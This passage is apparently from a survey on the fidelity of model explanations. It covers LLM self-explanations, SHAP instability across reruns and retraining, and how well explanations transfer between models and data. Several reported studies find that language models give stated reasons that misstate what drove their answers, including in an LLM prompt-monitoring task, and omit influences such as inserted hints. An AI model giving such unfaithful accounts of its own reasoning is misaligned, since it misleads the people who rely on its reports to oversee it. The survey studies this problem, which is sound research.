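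In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY tested both claims on two tasks. In the first, a model read an invented client profile with 18 features and chose one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated the risk of an invented chatbot prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. Each task had 100 cases. The team tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. They ran GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort and counted each level as a separate model, for a total of eight. Each model gave its decision and ranked the three features, chosen from a fixed list, that it said had influenced the decision most.

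For a feature f, let y be the original decision, x₋f the input with only f changed, and x₊f the input with f kept and the other changeable features removed. The necessity and sufficiency scores are

$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[M(x_{-f}) \neq y] \qquad PS(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[M(x_{+f}) = y]$$

where M is the model and n is the number of valid trials, at most three. To measure necessity for a client, the team replaced a feature with the most different valid value, so that the youngest age band became the oldest. To measure sufficiency, they marked the other 17 features as unknown. In the prompts, they simply deleted risky passages.

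| Average across the eight models | Advisor recommendation | Prompt monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited feature was more necessary than the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited feature was more sufficient than the weakest cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

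Another comparison used groups of features. In the advisor task, the first two cited features had a mean necessity of 0.640, against 0.617 for the two highest-scoring uncited features. The uncited pair scored slightly higher on sufficiency, at 0.345 against 0.323.

These comparisons make the explanations look worse than they are. The researchers selected the best uncited features from 15 candidates after seeing the scores, and each score came from at most three trials, so some features ranked highest partly by chance. If all 18 features mattered equally and their scores differed only by chance, the best uncited feature would still usually score higher than the weakest cited one. The models clearly weren't citing features at random. Across the 18 client features, the correlation between how often models cited a feature and its average necessity was 0.903. Perhaps the explanations identify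 what usually matters in the models' choice of advisor more reliably than what mattered for a particular client.

In prompt monitoring, the models were less accurate even about which factors usually affected their ratings. They cited attempts to bypass the chatbot's rules most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect. A reviewer who relied on the stated reasons would be misled about what drives the ratings.

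The instructions asked the models to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different, and whether the feature alone would determine it, so it is a weak defence to say that the models meant something else by "influenced". But a single ranking often can't satisfy both criteria. In the advisor task, the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the cited features had average correlations of only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

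The scores also depend on how much the researchers change. The mean necessity of the top-ranked reason was 0.311 when they replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, and 0.706 when they used one from a contrasting category. A profile with 17 unknown features is also quite unlike an ordinary client's, which is a familiar problem with deletion tests on attributions.

More reasoning effort helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to cite. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient feature fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. In prompt monitoring, it fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the cited features improved less consistently.

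### Whether models cite the same reasons

Pawar and colleagues also compared the features that different models cited as reasons for the same inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between two models was 0.676 for advisors and 0.729 for prompts. For advisors, this means two models typically shared about two of their three cited features. Two random sets of three from 18 features would share only half a feature on average, so the agreement is well above chance. The higher figure for prompts is weaker evidence of agreement, because a prompt has at most four risky passages and any two models that cite three of those present must share at least two.

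When models shared at least two reasons, they usually put them in the same order. Average agreement on order was 0.873 for advisors and 0.776 for prompts. Among the four GPT-5.4 settings, it reached 0.936 for advisors, as expected for settings of the same model.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence of fidelity. Models trained on similar text will learn similar criteria for a good match between a client and an advisor, and could all cite those criteria whether or not they used them.

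### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A model can also write a counterfactual explanation of its own answer. Researchers can easily check this explanation by submitting the changed input in a new conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so they could ask a model about every possible combination of values and find exactly where its answer changed. They then compared the counterfactuals the model gave with the closest ones that actually changed its answer.

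When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but the change was far larger than necessary. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth over $1.5 million, o3 in 46% of cases described the largest house the data allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This answer is correct but tells the reader almost nothing about where o3's prediction changes. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Averaged over all three datasets, the models found a closest counterfactual only 15% of the time with this instruction.

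The failures were not due to unstable answers, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data. The researchers reworded the question in 50 ways, and 91% of the model's failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. More capable models did no better overall.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion about large models. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and short texts so that the models' own classifications would change. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across all the models, it rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

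Kalyvas and colleagues treat this success rate as a measure of fidelity, which seems too generous. If a model rewrites "dull and predictable" as "engaging and enjoyable", almost any competent classifier will change its answer. A larger model could therefore succeed because it is better at reading and writing, even if it has no special information about itself. Comparing its edits with another model's would have helped to show whether such information contributed to its success. The house-price test is harder because the model must locate its own dividing line.

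Another prompt asked the models to list the words behind a classification before editing them. In 15 of 20 settings, its edits matched the words people had marked as important better than the edits from the other two prompts did, so it made the explanations more plausible. It did not reliably make them more faithful, since its success rate was higher than the plain prompt's in 11 settings and lower in 9.

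### Predicting the model's other answers

People often want an explanation so they can predict what a system will do. An explanation has high simulatability if a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to other inputs. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

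In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations predicted the models' answers to related questions. They generated the related questions, asked people what answer each explanation implied, and counted how often the model gave that answer. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, it did so about 80% of the time on average. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.012) with how well it predicted the model's other answers.

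The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted the answers with no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues added this comparison in 2026. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about matters such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in at most two features. Five other language models saw the first case and the tested model's answer, and predicted its answer to the second, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

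$$NSG = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and Acc is the accuracy of the predictions. An explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 86% would add 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, for a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations improved the predictions. The average gain was much smaller for moral dilemmas (6%) than for diabetes (43%).

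Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if the explanation came from a different model. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had given for the same answer.

| Family of the tested model | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
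| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is statistically clear in all five families, but small. A stand-in model with no access to the original model's workings provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain could therefore come from reminding the predictor what a reasonable model would consider.

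Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. The explanations didn't seem to conceal social bias in general. In the income task, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changes in sex, race and age made little difference. Some failures were unavoidable because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Even with this limit, Qwen3-32B's explanations could have achieved a gain of up to 78%, but they achieved only 36%.

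The evidence that human readers benefit is much weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants did best when an explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. Persuasive details that had no bearing on the model's next answer misled some of them.

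Language models in the same role gained far more than people did, about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with language models may therefore poorly predict what people would gain. Gains also depend on the choice of questions. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people gained 6 points on questions that supplied extra context but lost 2 on questions written by GPT-3.5.

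The simulatability tests don't show a clear advantage for reasoning that a model writes before it answers over explanations it writes afterwards. Hong and Roth found that the stronger language model's accuracy rose by 14.9 points with reasoning written beforehand and 15.6 points with explanations written afterwards. Mayne and colleagues also found that reasoning traces helped predictors. Such reasoning therefore contains useful information about the model, but it isn't a complete record of what determined the answer.

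### Training models to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether training could improve self-explanation. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B", and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer. They chose the cases so that the answer changed about half the time. Before the training in self-explanation, the model answered that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, and its full description of what would happen without the hint was correct 8.9% of the time.

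After training on examples of the original model's behaviour, a copy of that model described the behaviour correctly 83.4% of the time. A different model of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1% with the same kind of training. This gap is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than the small differences between explanations in the simulatability test. However, the trained copy was describing the original model, not itself, and the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions. A developer would still need to check whether the skill extends to influences not included in the training.

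A model may also be able to detect an influence on its answer without mentioning it in an explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions. Training on yes-or-no questions taught two small models to recognise when an insertion had changed their answer, but their explanations still tended to leave it out. The researchers then rewarded explanations that mentioned the insertion if it had changed the answer and omitted it if it had not.

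With random words, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its appearance in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. The paper reports 0.664 and 0.607 for opinions and the same two figures for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a mistake. Learning to mention random words helped Llama a little with opinions (a correlation of 0.178) but didn't help Qwen.

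The training also used records of what had influenced each model at the start, some of which may have become out of date as training changed the model. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement could have come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old records. The explanations also became shorter, which made false mentions less likely but may have removed useful context.

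Training a model to explain its answers faithfully requires first testing what influenced them. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its training examples around a word identified as influential, and calls them "pseudo-faithful" because fully faithful examples are unavailable. A model trained on the results of removal tests will learn to report those results, including the errors.

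### Checking explanations against internal values

Researchers can change a model's internal values as well as its input. Li and colleagues ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its internal values with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. They then asked models to predict the outcome of such replacements. Qwen3-8B described the result correctly 5% of the time before training on this task and 64% after, compared with 54% for Llama trained to explain Qwen.

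Researchers can also apply attribution methods inside a model. Its internal values are hard to interpret individually because each may be involved in many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites these values as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but the label doesn't show how the feature affects the output.

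Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on 116 such features from GPT-2 Small, a language model released in 2019. They trained simple classifiers on the features to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

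SHAP tracked the size of a feature's effect moderately well, with correlations of 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network. It hardly tracked its direction, with correlations of −0.054 and −0.157, neither of which was distinguishable from zero.

The test shows that a correct explanation of a classifier can be a poor guide to the language model that supplied its features, because the two may use those features differently. It doesn't show that SHAP was unfaithful to the classifiers it explained, and for the linear classifier the SHAP values were exact.

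The way the researchers averaged the SHAP values also made the direction hard to detect. In the linear case, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight in the classifier multiplied by the difference between its average in the 2,000 test sentences and its average in the 100 baseline sentences. Both groups came from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of that difference are largely due to chance. The weights had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects. SHAP values for individual sentences avoid this problem, but in a related test that switched features off, their correlations with direction among active features were only 0.144 and 0.094.

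For the neural network classifier, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the effects in GPT-2. All three explained the same classifier, so they could agree about it and still be wrong about GPT-2.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a favourable or unfavourable clause, SHAP had a 79% chance of ranking a changed feature above an unchanged one. When they deleted a word that carried the sentiment, the chance was 52%, and random ranking would give 50%. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes across many features, so none stands out.

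## Whether explanations and fidelity results carry over to other data, models and fields

Nearly every fidelity result comes from testing one version of an explanation method on particular models trained on particular data. A lender that wants to explain its own model has a different model and different data, so it needs to know how much of the published work still applies.

The method itself is the easiest thing to reuse, since LIME and SHAP run on almost any model. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a software library for testing explanations, loads either with a couple of lines of code. Methods that use a model's internal values are harder to reuse. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image networks. Seven of the networks were vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how much each patch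 should draw on the others. Two of the methods were designed for transformers, but they worked as intended on only one of the seven because they had no rules for the ways newer transformers combine patches. The software for one of these methods could still have produced heatmaps for the other six by falling back on generic rules.

### Rerunning the explainer

SHAP can give two different explanations of the same model's prediction for the same applicant, because the values that replace absent features usually come from a random sample of past cases, called the background data. Under the original loan formula, income got 2.125 and history got 1.625 when all four kinds of applicant were equally common in the background. Suppose the software draws only four background applicants, of whom two have only a steady income, one has neither advantage and one has both. Income then gets 0.875 and history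 gets 2.625. Even with 100 randomly drawn applicants, history would get the larger value in about 6% of runs, so two runs would disagree about which feature ranks first about 11% of the time.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this happens with trained models. One random seed controlled model training and another controlled the choice of background data. Changing only the second seed shows how much the explanation varies when the model, input and prediction are fixed. They ran SHAP five times for each person in the test data and compared all ten pairs of runs. Each run used 100 background cases, as SHAP's official tutorials often do. The table gives their results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

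| Dataset | People tested | Pairs of runs with different leading features | People for whom the five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The SHAP values changed little, so a test that measured only the distance between two sets of values would have shown almost no problem. But when several features have similar SHAP values, small changes are enough to reorder them. For one applicant in the German data, the model was 94% confident of a bad credit risk. One run ranked the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features, while another ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. Across the five runs, existing credits ranged from second place to eleventh.

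Runs agree more often when the background sample is larger. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three lists fell from 49% with 100 background cases to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using the whole training set almost eliminated the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues also summarised the background data as 100 cluster centres. The runs then agreed much more with each other, but often on a different list from the one computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the top-three lists differed from the full-data list, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor reason to choose a method of reducing the background data.

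Running SHAP once for all 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. A lender could therefore run it five times for a single refused applicant in under a minute, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend checking whether the top-ranked feature came first only because of random sampling.

### Retraining the model

Retraining a model can also change how its features are ranked. Caraker and colleagues, who proved that some instability is unavoidable when correlated features are interchangeable, measured how often this happens in 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost (boosted-tree) models on each dataset, changing only the random seed, and compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair came out in its less common order in at least 3 of the 20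 models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

The paper's introduction says the "most important feature" changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey did not measure that. It counted a dataset as unstable if even one pair of features was unstable, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and so more chances to be counted as unstable. Caraker and colleagues consider 68% conservative because 20 models can miss an unstable pair, but chance can also raise the figure. A pair that reverses in only 5% of models has about an 8% chance of reversing in at least 3 out of 20, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs would probably count as unstable. The general finding does not depend much on the training settings, since three different settings gave rates between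 50% and 75% on eight of the datasets.

Caraker and colleagues also checked whether published SHAP rankings survive retraining. Several studies have ranked the features in a well-known breast cancer dataset, which describes the size and shape of cell nuclei. With 50 retrained models, the order of some closely related features was nearly a coin toss:

| Pair of features | Correlation | How often the order reversed |
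|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

These figures show that a claim such as "perimeter matters more than area" needs support from more than one trained model. The broader claim that the models rely on the size of the nucleus could easily still hold, because radius, perimeter and area all measure size. The researchers used their own models and did not repeat each study's analysis, so the figures don't show that any particular study would have come out differently.

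*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) attributes this instability in boosted trees to the order in which the trees are built. If two features carry nearly the same information, the first tree may use either one by chance. That feature gets most of the credit for the shared information, because the other is less useful for correcting the errors left to later trees. XGBoost's randomness comes from sampling rows and columns, and when Caraker and colleagues turned this sampling off, all 50 of their models produced identical rankings. A lender could also turn it off to make its rankings look stable, but the stability would last only until the data changed. When the researchers kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, they found 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when they varied the seed.

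Rankings of correlated features can also be stable. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of features in 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an online lender, even though applicants' ages had a correlation of 0.86 with the length of their credit histories. Age contributed about three times as much as the length of the credit history, so retraining never reversed their order. But in their simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses, the main reason given to 43% of refused applicants would have depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used.

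Training a neural network involves several sources of randomness. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 networks and varied one source at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They compared the attributions of two networks only when both predicted the same class. Equally accurate networks sometimes based the same prediction on different features. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between the networks' top features the most, while on images the effects of the three sources differed less. A developer who tests stability only by reshuffling the training data could therefore underestimate how much explanations vary between networks.

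Whether retraining the model or rerunning SHAP changes explanations more seems to depend on the amount of data. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, retraining generally changed them more on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, and rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two with about 45,000. A large lender could therefore remove much of the instability by using more background data. A hospital with a few hundred patients probably couldn't, because its retrained models themselves differ from one another.

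### Changing the variant of the method

SHAP is a family of programs. Kernel SHAP works with any model and estimates SHAP values from a sample of feature combinations. Other versions use the structure of a particular type of model to calculate the values faster or exactly. Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, tested whether the choice of version matters in drug research. For each of ten proteins, they trained models to predict which compounds act on it, using 2,048 yes-or-no features of each compound's chemical structure. The models were highly accurate, so inaccurate predictions can't account for the results.

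One study compared Kernel SHAP, a general method, with specialised methods on four types of model. For random forests, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.97. For a neural network and two types of support vector machine (classifiers that compare a new case with stored examples), Kernel SHAP's explanations differed clearly from those of the specialised methods. Kernel SHAP attributed 90% of the total importance to fewer than 20% of the features. For the support vector machines, the specialised methods needed about 60% of the features to reach the same share. A chemist would therefore get very different ideas of how much of a molecule's structure the model was using, depending on the method.

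Kernel SHAP's disagreement with the exact Shapley values probably arises partly because 2,048 features have far too many combinations for it to sample well. Some of the difference may also come from explaining a different quantity, because the specialised methods for support vector machines report their exact values on a logarithmic scale. Kernel SHAP's values for the two support vector machines had a correlation of 0.94 with each other, even though they agreed poorly with the exact values for both. Someone who used only Kernel SHAP might wrongly conclude that the two models worked in much the same way.

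Lamens and Bajorath ran a retraining test, which did not reveal the problem. They removed the features that each method ranked lowest, retrained the models and found similar accuracy whichever method had ranked the features. About 50 features were enough for a moderately accurate model, so a ranking could do well on this test by putting enough useful features near the top, even if it got their relative importance wrong.

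Krishna and colleagues call such conflicts between explanation methods the "disagreement problem". Lamens and Bajorath recommend using a general and a specialised method together and checking whether they agree. This is a sensible precaution, though agreement doesn't prove that either is right. Disagreement is more informative because it means that at least one method is inaccurate or that the two answer different questions.

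### Moving to new data

People often use a model on data unlike its training data, and a fidelity score from the original data may not apply there. Chrysostomou and Aletras (*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, 2022) were, to their knowledge, the first to test this for post-hoc explanations. They trained the language model BERT on one collection of reviews and applied five attribution methods to its predictions on that collection and two others. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rescaling both so that higher was better.

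Fidelity scores often rose on unfamiliar reviews, contrary to the researchers' expectation, but so did the scores of a control that assigned importance to words at random. The table gives the comprehensiveness scores for a model trained on Yelp reviews, mostly of restaurants and other businesses. Scaled attention multiplies the weight the model gives each word internally by that weight's gradient.

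| Reviews the model was tested on | Random words | DeepLIFT | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST (single sentences about films) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT's score rises from 0.16 to 0.23, but this may not reflect better fidelity. It beats the random words by exactly 0.04 in every row, so the whole rise could come from something unrelated to the explanation. A likely cause is that the model is easier to disturb on unfamiliar text, so removing almost any words lowers its confidence.

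Some explanations were no better than chance. When Chrysostomou and Aletras trained a model on reviews of musical instruments and tested it on reviews of groceries, randomly chosen words scored 0.27 on comprehensiveness, higher than DeepLIFT at 0.25 and unscaled attention at 0.22. Scaled attention was the only method that beat this random control in every comparison. They recommend using an explanation method on new data only if it scores above the control. The control is easy to run and can identify useless explanations, but the size of the gap between a method and the control is hard to compare across datasets, because removing a tenth of a sentence is different from removing a tenth of a long review.

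*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) goes further by giving a limit on how much fidelity can be lost. It concerns sparse autoencoders and similar tools. Let M be a table of the average product of each pair of a language model's internal values over a collection of texts. The loss of fidelity, Δ, when someone takes a tool fitted to old texts and uses it on new ones satisfies

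$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

where γ is a number calculated from the old texts, and the double bars measure the overall size of the difference between the two tables. A user can therefore estimate the risk before generating any explanations. In tests on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, another small language model, the loss was smallest when the new texts came from a different period and larger when they came from a different field or when someone had altered them to mislead the model. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large difference between the tables is a warning and doesn't prove that fidelity has fallen.

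A new field usually means a new model as well as new data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports fidelity for SHAP and LIME on two tabular datasets, averaged over several models of nearly equal accuracy. On a scale where random attributions score about 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on California house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality. LIME scored higher on both datasets, so someone relying on the housing results would have chosen the better method for the wine data but greatly overestimated how faithful its explanations would be.

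### Whether any method wins throughout

Agarwal and colleagues compared six explanation methods on eight tabular datasets, using 11 measures of fidelity and stability, and no method came first on every measure. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did best on PGI, the test that adds noise to the features an explanation ranks highest. Integrated gradients were the most stable when the input changed slightly. SHAP did poorly on some of the simplest models. For a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted to a probability) trained on home-loan data, SHAP shared 20% of its top features with the right answer, compared with 15% for random attributions and 91% for LIME.

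SHAP did poorly in Agarwal and colleagues' test but was nearly perfect in Carmichael and Scheirer's, although both used models with a known formula. The results differ mostly because the two tests defined the right answer differently. Agarwal and colleagues used the model's coefficients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each feature, so gradients matched them almost automatically. For a weighted sum, SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so even a feature with a large coefficient gets a SHAP value of zero if the applicant's value is average. SHAP's poor result therefore matters to a lender that wants to know how a small change in a feature would affect the score, but not to one that wants to divide the score among the features.

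The same method can also score very differently on two measures that are both called fidelity. In *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, Naretto, Bodria and colleagues applied LIME to a boosted-tree model that predicted people's incomes. LIME's local linear model reproduced 98% of the original model's decisions on the altered inputs used to fit it, but LIME's weights had an average correlation of only 0.03 with the effects of removing the features. SHAP scored lower on the first measure, at 88%, and higher on the second, at 0.36. LIME reproduced the model's decisions near the input but did not usefully show which features mattered, so reporting its fidelity as 98% would be accurate but misleading.

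Results on text are no more consistent. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on film reviews and found DeepLIFT the most faithful overall, SHAP the closest to the words people had marked, and integrated gradients the most concise. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's experiment, DeepLIFT was much less faithful than scaled attention, which Dhaini and colleagues did not test. The two teams also used different language models and different versions of the fidelity tests, so neither result refutes the other.

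In genetics, *Position* (2026) tested explanations of models that predict where certain proteins attach to DNA. Integrated gradients did best for most of the proteins. But for two proteins included as difficult cases, whichever method was used, deleting the positions it ranked highest barely changed the model's output. Testing the method only on the other proteins would not have revealed this.

For images, changing the network can change how explanation methods rank. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) introduces Ra-NEM, which had the highest average fidelity of nine methods across four networks. It came first on three of them but fifth on VGG16. Nishankar and colleagues ranked methods by how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside a box drawn around the object. The correlation between the rankings for two networks averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and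 0 means no relation. GradCAM's brightest point fell inside the box 98% of the time on ResNet-50, an older type of image network, but 55% of the time on one of the newer transformers, below the 61% for points chosen at random.

That measure is closer to plausibility than to fidelity, since a network may rely on the background. The results also depend on how researchers define a hit. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the heatmap lay within the object's exact outline, GradCAM's perfect scores on three networks fell to between 0.51 and 0.60. Similarly, *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that, for images of skin, the choice of brightness threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted could reverse the ranking of methods. Nishankar and colleagues also ran a fidelity test, but it barely distinguished between the methods, perhaps because they ran it only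 20 times per image instead of the usual 100.

Differences in fidelity scores between networks can also come from the explanation methods. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared four types of network that find faults in silicon wafers, first using an explanation method suited to each one. On a deletion test where lower is better, one network scored 0.22 and another 0.49. With RISE, which works with any network, all four scored below 0.13. Some networks had looked much harder to explain than others mainly because of the methods used to explain them.

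### What to reuse and what to test again

A lender can safely reuse the code for an explanation method and any property that has been proved, such as that exact SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline. It can also reuse the design of a fidelity test, preferably with random attributions as a control. Published fidelity scores can help it choose two or three methods to try first, as long as the test measured what the lender wants to know, but they don't replace testing those methods on its own model.

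After retraining, the lender should generate new explanations and repeat the fidelity test, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed. If the model stays the same but the applicants change, explanations of past decisions are as true as before, but the average fidelity score may no longer apply, so the lender should repeat the test on a sample of the new applicants. It should also check fidelity separately for important groups, because an average over everyone would hide differences between them. Agarwal and colleagues found that the fidelity of SHAP explanations differed noticeably between men and women in census data on income.

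Retesting is much easier if the lender keeps good records. Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes attributions should state which model they explained, its training data, the exact output they explained (such as a probability or the raw score behind it) and the baseline they used. Hwang and colleagues' results are a good reason to record the random seeds and the number of background cases too. Without these details, a team that gets a different leading feature next year won't know whether the model changed or SHAP drew a different sample.

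## Whether what an explanation says holds beyond the model

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether an explanation is true of a model, but scientists usually want to learn about the phenomenon being modeled. They train a model to predict who has a disease or which molecules are toxic, generate an explanation, and read it as a finding about the disease or the molecules. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, cite examples of this practice from neuroscience, physics, economics, medicine and several other fields. They argue that accuracy and fidelity cannot justify this step, however high both are.

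### From the model to the phenomenon

A scientist who explains a model usually has two kinds of evidence. Tests on new data show that the model's predictions match what happens, and fidelity tests show that the explanation matches the model. Oh and Jin draw this as a chain, where f is the phenomenon, h is the model, g is the explanation, and each item approximates the one to its left:

$$f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g$$

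Even perfect scores on both kinds of test would not show that g describes how f works, because neither involves the structure of f. Oh and Jin use "structure" to mean f's causes, its mechanism and how the outcome would change if something else changed.

In a 2021 study, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps were right about the networks. But the markers had nothing to do with the infection and predicted it only because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. On X-rays from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

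The new hospitals exposed this shortcut because it stopped working there. Suppose that sick patients everywhere lie down for their X-rays while healthy ones stand. A model that uses posture and a model that uses the lungs would then make the same predictions at every hospital, so no accuracy test could tell them apart. A faithful explanation would show which model the scientist had, but only to someone who already knew that posture is not a symptom. This is easy to know with X-rays, but similar distinctions are much harder to make among hundreds of kinds of gut bacteria. Oh and Jin point out that one sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would show which feature the model uses. Finding or creating that case also requires knowing the difference between the disease and the posture.

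Their last case is a model that is right about every possible input. For instance, if a crop's yield depends on the area of a rectangular field, a model could compute the area from the length L and width W as

$$\frac{(L+W)^2-(L-W)^2}{4}$$

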